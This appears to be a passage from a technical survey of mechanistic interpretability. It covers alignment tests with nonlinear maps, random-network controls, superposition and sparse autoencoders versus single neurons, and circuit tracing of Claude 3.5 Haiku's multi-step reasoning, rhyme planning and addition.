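Distributed alignment search uses rotations, so it can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Networks may encode some features in more complicated ways, and the underlying definition of alignment doesn't require straight directions, so one might want to allow any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes empty. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

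- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all possible texts do.
- Every layer gives each input a different state, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though the second and third can fail. Roughly, the map can decode the input from the network's state, compute what the algorithm would do, and output a state that leads to the required answer. The map can therefore do all of the algorithm's computation, as long as the network keeps its inputs distinct.

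The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but experiments suggest that the problem extends to them. For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm that tracks which of the two names is repeated, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a small neural network as the map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On the equality task, their most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

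One response is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps were a much better guide to what the 410-million-parameter model had learned, since their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to 100% only after full training. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they had learned some of the task too. The restriction also needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise a compromise between the map's accuracy and its complexity. Hewitt and Liang faced the same problem with probes, and researchers never agreed on a general solution.

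Another response is to require the map to work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a program can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Generalisation is therefore a useful check, but the new cases have to differ enough from the training cases, because the same kind of map had passed a test on held-out sentences when the names were familiar.

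### Dead salmon and random networks

Researchers can also repeat an analysis on an untrained network, as Hewitt and Manning did with their probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

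The paper argues that interpretability needs similar controls, because probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes comparing the score on the trained network with the scores on *B* random ones:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps would fail this test, because no trained network can beat a random one that already scores 100%.

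Probes for whether a film review was positive also failed. They beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers because, as in Hewitt and Liang's tests, much of the answer can be predicted from the words themselves.

A test on place names measured how much geographic information a model's layers add to what the words already provide. A probe on Pythia-160M's token embeddings, the initial list of numbers for each token, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When layers with random weights processed these embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model finished clearly ahead of the random ones. The model's layers had therefore learned something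 about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

These controls can show that a method finds something in a trained network that random networks lack, but not which of several explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of the redundancy that Wang and colleagues' completeness test was meant to catch. Two units, A and B, both copy an input *x*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so circuits with only A, only B or both all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and no sensible preference can break the tie because the units are interchangeable.

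More interventions can settle this case. If we set A to 1 when *x* is 0, the network's output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. So when a network contains redundant mechanisms, researchers may need to test more interventions rather than look for a simpler explanation.

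### Choosing between explanations

Researchers can't run every intervention on a large model, so they may still have to choose between explanations that fit equally well. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think there is a definite explanation of a network's behaviour to find, because the network's own computations over its learned representations already amount to one. They say researchers should look for a compact description of those computations whose intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, since matching the outputs isn't enough. This approach depends on their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise.

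By this standard, "counts the inputs" is a better description of the XOR neurons than NAND or NOR, because it captures all three levels of activation. But the standard includes no rule for weighing a closer match against a simpler description.

The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, takes further criteria from several accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. It concludes that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, and two virtues called unification and co-explanation, which concern how well an explanation ties separate facts together. The account that reconciled the two rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements is a good example of an explanation that does this.

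Virtues such as simplicity are a reasonable guide, but they won't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not do so in their networks, and they question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

They also ask whether one explanation has to be chosen over the others. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two successful explanations is true.

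Different explanations can also answer different questions. In the network with two copies of *x*, naming either unit correctly answers the question of what is enough to produce the behaviour. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both, because removing one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Once these are fixed, it is an objective matter which explanations do best, and researchers should report all of them if several tie.

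This doesn't remove the ambiguity in the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues had already specified the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation they would accept. Their results refute the claim that passing these tests identifies a unique circuit or algorithm. They cast much less doubt on claims that all the successful explanations share. For example, the two readings of the XOR neurons differ on which neuron is the NAND gate, but both require each neuron's activation to fall as more inputs are switched on. A researcher can test that requirement without choosing between the readings.

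## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons as rival units of analysis

An explanation of a network describes what its parts do, so researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Between 2023 and 2025, many researchers cataloguing what large language models had learned hardly looked at individual neurons. They thought that a model's concepts were mixed together across its neurons, and they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. In late 2026, several teams argued that the neurons had been interpretable all along.

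### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues had proposed superposition on the strength of a single circuit in an image classifier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it does occur in small networks built for the purpose. Their network squeezes a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

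*x*′ = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction the network uses to represent one feature, and *b* is a list of constants. Every feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters chose.

The five features can't each have their own axis because *h* has only two numbers. When the features were on all the time, the network represented only the two most important. It represented all five when they were rarely on, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

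A simplified version shows what the network gains. Take five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and leave out the constants. These are the readings before the cut-off at zero:

| Features on at full strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the cut-off changes both negative readings to zero, which is correct. Only the two readings of 0.31 are wrong, and their squares add up to 0.19. A network that used its two dimensions for just two of the features would make no error on those and an error of 1 on each of the other three, or 0.6 on average. The pentagon is clearly better as long as only one feature is on at a time. The trained network also learned slightly negative constants, which reduce the unwanted 0.31s, and longer directions,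 which make up for what the constants subtract from the reading for the feature that is on.

The readings in the second row are badly wrong, because the highest belongs to feature 2, which is absent. How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then exactly one is on in 98% of the cases where any are on. If each is on half the time, the figure is 16%.

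The cut-off matters as much as the rarity, because Elhage and colleagues show that without it a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. They call it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. They generated the rare, independent features themselves, so their experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but not that language models contain it.

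### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition, the claim that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, would explain why neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they fire in response to unrelated things. But polysemanticity can have other causes, so observing it doesn't establish superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one along (0.9, 0.4) and the other along (0.4, 0.9). Both neurons respond to both features because neither feature lines up with a single neuron. This isn't superposition, since the layer has as many neurons as features.

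A model can also perform better when a neuron mixes concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to prevent mixing by training models in which few neurons fire at once, but they gave up because of this argument and their own failed attempts.

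Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no neurons or preferred axes, but it could still hold more features than it has dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested one, because superposition is useful only if few features are active at once. Researchers can therefore look for a long list of directions that can reproduce any given activation when a few are added together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken and colleagues arrived at this approach independently.

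A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *x*, turns it into a much longer list *h*, and turns that back into an approximation *x*′:

*h* = *f*(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x*′ = *W*_d*h* + *b*_d

In the simplest version, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *W*_d are the learned directions, usually called features, and each entry of *h* is the strength of one feature. The constants *b*ₑ and *b*_d are learned too. If the columns have length 1, the loss is

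‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* × (sum of the entries of *h*)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, the second rewards using few active features, and *λ* sets their relative weight. Researchers don't have to label anything or decide in advance which concepts to look for, which was a large part of the method's appeal.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If only one feature is present, at strength *a*, and the autoencoder assigns it the value *h*, the loss is (*a* − *h*)² + *λh*. This is lowest when *h* = *a* − *λ*/2, so with *a* = 4 and *λ* = 1 the assigned value is 3.5. Later designs reduce this bias, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

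A second side effect is harder to remove. If a network represents "red" and "triangle" along two directions at right angles, a red triangle incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red triangle" feature halfway between them would reproduce the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. An autoencoder with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by adding that feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The features that describe activations most briefly may not be the ones the network uses.

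### The Golden Gate Bridge and other features

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. The features were much easier to describe than the neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The team also looked for a metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

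The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began saying it was the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the effect to the public as a demonstration that one can find a concept inside a model and strengthen it.

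Other, more abstract features were better evidence. One fired on errors in Python, C and Scheme, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up on correct code made the model output a false error message, and turning it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the fault. Another feature fired on functions that add, including one that only calls another function that adds. When the team forced it on for a function that multiplies, the model gave foo(1, 2) as 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

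These experiments partly meet Harding's second condition, that the network uses the information. The team had named the features based on the text that activates them, and the names predicted the effects of changing them. But the predictions were loose, and five or ten times a feature's maximum is far outside the range of ordinary use. As with the illusory directions, changing the model's output this way doesn't establish what causes its normal behaviour. Templeton and colleagues do offer some evidence on normal use, since the addition feature was among the ten that contributed most when the model ran code containing an addition.

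The names mostly describe the text that activates a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the name, and the match got worse as the activation got weaker. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by this measure, text that activates the bridge feature at its median strength is irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The curve neuron 3b:379 had the same problem, since it too fired weakly far more often than strongly.

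The team also tested whether the autoencoder had just rediscovered neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is far above chance, because correlations in simulated random data never reached 0.02. Both points are fair, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the feature, which is much more than chance would produce but far from a match.

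### What the reconstruction loses

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. To find out whether the unexplained variance matters, researchers can replace the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and run the rest of the model.

Researchers often report the quality of an autoencoder's reconstruction as a share of the loss recovered. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, and it rises to 10.0 when a layer's activations are set to zero and to 2.4 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 units, or 95%. But setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested measuring how much less training would produce an equally bad model. By his estimate,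 inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Analyzing circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which could degrade the predictions further.

Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is hard to do well, because it requires the right curve relating loss to computation, and that autoencoders could be useful even with a bad score. The estimate is rough, but it was a useful corrective to the percentages.

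Enlarging the autoencoder did not reliably add concepts. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% of the 1 million in the smallest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also took 22 safety-related features published for the smallest autoencoder, looked for related ones among those published for the largest, and found only 7. This tally is weak evidence, because Anthropic had published only selections of features and one commenter was 80% confident that a proper search would find more.

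In a cleaner test in 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model and changed only the random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features and a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of *h* shared more features between runs. The other 70% may still be real, since each run could find a different part of a very long list. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a concept because they fail to find a feature for it, or assume that a feature they do find is one of the model's own units.

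Sparse autoencoders can also give plausible results on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic pipeline wrote descriptions of the resulting features and scored how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A random network still receives real text and keeps different words apart, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. Features that track faults in three programming languages are much harder to explain this way, but a high average score for the descriptions is not evidence that training produced the features described.

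### Simple baselines

The steering demonstration did not compare steering with other methods. Asking a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge also works, and it requires no sparse autoencoder. In 2025, AxBench, a benchmark from Potts's group, made the comparison on a large set of concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

| Task and scale | Sparse autoencoder | A simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
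| Detecting a concept (AUROC, chance is 0.5) | about 0.70 | about 0.94, difference of averages |
| Steering towards a concept (0 to 2) | about 0.17 | about 0.89, prompting |

The difference of averages, which Marks and Tegmark used for truth, needs labelled examples, whereas the autoencoder features in the first row were chosen by their written descriptions alone. When the researchers used the same labelled examples to choose the features, the detection score rose to about 0.92, so the poor detection was largely due to the descriptions. Steering still performed poorly with the better-chosen features. But no method that works on a model's internal states, with or without an autoencoder, beat prompting at AxBench's basic steering task.

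In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap. Some gap is to be expected, because a probe on the raw activations can also use information that is lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

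*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* appeared in 2026 as a reply to AxBench. The two results may not conflict, because AxBench scored particular autoencoders with particular ways of choosing a feature and its strength, and a better choice of any of these could change the ranking. AxBench did refute the assumption that features would obviously be the best way to steer a model's behaviour.

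Autoencoders are also least useful for detecting concepts that already have labels. Researchers built them to discover concepts that nobody had thought to label, and neither comparison tests that. But they are risky for discovery too, because an autoencoder might miss a concept, produce a spurious one, or split a concept differently the next time it is trained.

### Back to neurons

An older alternative requires no second network. In a current language model, each neuron usually computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and combines them:

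activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *g* is well below zero, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron has little effect. If *g* = 2 and *u* = −1, the activation is about −1.76, and the neuron adds that multiple of its fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Because the activation can have either sign, researchers treat the two signs as separate "poles", which may have different functions.

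Cammarata's October 2026 essay also reported a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% more combine two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. He thinks mixed neurons in Qwen3-32B branch out during training, as in InceptionV1. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

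In November, Tigges and other colleagues of his at Goodfire published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feedforward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the team silenced the 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts that had the weakest activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If strong activations account for nearly all of the model's performance, a description of a neuron only has to explain those, and the puzzling weak responses matter less.

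They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time. In the second, they removed the neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best such simulation could have repaired. In the third, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did.

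The first test is easy because random text rarely mentions any state, so a neuron for Colorado would pass even if it also fired on every other state. Simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the right activation strength on the right word, and the prediction is scored by its effect on the model. However, it covered only strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons by their outputs instead of by what makes them fire. They read the outputs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the J-lens, a tool for putting internal states into words. One neuron pushes the model towards "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention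 John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Changing what a model recalls about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons tended to represent things related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons whose individual meanings still relate to it.

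Researchers have now tried single neurons on some of the practical tests that had proved difficult for autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they steer models about as well as trained methods do. The steering result is respectable because using neurons requires no extra training, whereas Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

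### Disputes that measurement can settle

How few neurons a model needs depends on which neurons are counted. The experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B left untouched a "shared" expert that every token passes through. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same rise in loss.

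Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai also found that the share is often larger. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest 21.5%. Because the largest model has so many more neurons, the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction completely therefore means reading more neurons in a larger model, even if every neuron is perfectly clear. Neither the percentage nor the count shows that individual neurons are unclear.

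In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in experts came from sorting the tokens first. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet repeated the check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

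The texts used in the tests matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. People would most like to know what a model is doing in these situations, and a description that fits ordinary text may fail there. This is a good objection that more experiments can answer.

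Language models may use superposition in some parts and not in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feedforward layers, because the residual stream has much more to fit into its space and interference everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, the two camps have partly been talking about different parts of the model. The 2024 autoencoders worked on the residual stream, where individual numbers were never expected to mean much, so clean neurons in the feedforward layers don't remove the need to find directions in the residual stream. The 2023 autoencoders worked on neurons, so the new results challenge their rationale directly, although a one-layer model from that time may have had messier neurons than today's models.

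### What counts as one concept

Cammarata writes that the 90% figure varies with how far into the weak activations one looks and with what counts as "one thing", such as whether two similar idioms in different languages count once or twice. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Two raters could agree on every activation and still disagree about whether the neuron represents one concept or three. inneratom-ai plans to test the figure with a labelling study, which can show whether other raters agree with Cammarata but will have to adopt some rule for dividing up concepts.

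The tool can also make a neuron look like a mixture. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" jobs turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the audit had missed because it covered only earlier words. Similarly, the "John" neuron has two jobs if its cases are sorted by topic but only one if they are sorted by output.

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder choose its number of features, and a larger number tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so the researchers partly decide how fine the concepts will be. By contrast, the size of the network fixes the number of neurons. This is an advantage for describing the network as it is, though it doesn't guarantee that one neuron will match one human word.

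Testing predictions can narrow the disagreement even when it can't settle it. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "Tornado". The two words have little in common in meaning, but both end in "ado". Someone who thinks the neuron detects that ending should expect it to respond to "avocado" too, while someone who thinks it represents two unrelated concepts has no reason to expect this.

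## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two studies that traced the steps behind individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024 that Anthropic has since replaced. Olah, who proposed in 2020 that researchers study networks somewhat like organisms, co-wrote both.

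### A replacement model for one prompt

The team first trained a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features, few of which are active at once. But it predicts a feedforward network's output from that network's input, instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Researchers can then follow the effect of one readable feature on another without tracing it through the neurons.

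In the team's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

*a*(*l*) = *f*(*E*(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*y*′(*l*) = *D*(1, *l*) *a*(1) + *D*(2, *l*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*l*, *l*) *a*(*l*)

Here *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *f* sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The list *a*(*l*) holds the feature strengths, and *y*′(*l*) is the prediction of the feedforward network's real output, *y*(*l*).

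The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. Such errors accumulate across layers. When the team replaced all the feedforward networks of a smaller test model with a transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original predicted the correct token, but with a probability below 80%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small open model on its own test prompts, so the figure depends heavily on the text.

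To get closer to the original, the team builds a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt. They run the real model, record the error *y*(*l*) − *y*′(*l*) at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed quantity. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from that run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the real one. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the outputs match because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

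With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum to which every earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.5 from a "Dallas" feature and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is 4.0, half of it from "Texas". An attribution graph records these contributions as arrows between features, leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so their contributions can't be traced back any further.

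Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program scores each feature by its influence on the answer along all paths and removes the weakest. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. When the model abbreviated the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the abbreviation, so the team treated the three features as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the labour. However, when *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language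 Models* (2026) extended the tracing method to images, human experts still worked out the final circuits.

The simplified diagrams therefore depend on judgement, and they describe the replacement model. The team chose the groups of features before measuring any effects, then tested the diagrams by changing the features' contributions inside the real model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both a shortcut and two-step reasoning.

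When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The "say a capital" features hardly changed. The team then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because the prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the swapped features belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from the real model, so the test could have failed. The test was lenient, though, because the team typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

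Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same pattern in Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features but also uses shortcuts.

### The rhyme before the line

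Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it starts writing the line that will end in a rhyme. They had expected it to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons.

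Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the whole line, for example to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about rain, for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green". But the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

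*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can't reproduce these experiments because the model is proprietary. Researchers have instead looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, which suggests that the model improvised.

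Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they added the difference between the average activations for two rhymes, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They conclude that planning is universal in models of this kind. But their steering worked most consistently on the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word might change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan ahead and uses that word only when it produces the rhyme.

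Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between these possibilities by patching the last word and the line break in turn. Patching the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, so that model had moved the information there. Patching it had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word, even though a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three models.

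A plan should also shape the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found simple planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models. A feature for "accountant" led the 14-billion-parameter model to write "an" rather than "a". In couplets, they could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the steered lines made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did.

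In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He thinks this limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it.

A different method gives the finding some support. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2026 Anthropic study that translated activations at the line break into English, found the intention to end on "rabbit", and changed it to "mouse". Steering the model by the difference made it write "mouse" about half the time. So Claude 3.5 Haiku probably did plan some of its rhymes, but most of the open models tested don't seem to keep a usable plan at the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B.

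### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that activates features for answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

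The team calls features such as this 6-and-9 feature lookup-table features, because they resemble entries in a memorised addition table. A network of this kind can't go straight from the digits to a general feature for their sum. Such a feature would receive one amount, *f*(*x*), from the first digit and another, *g*(*y*), from the second, and fire if the total passed a threshold. To detect a sum of 5, it would have to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

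[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide.

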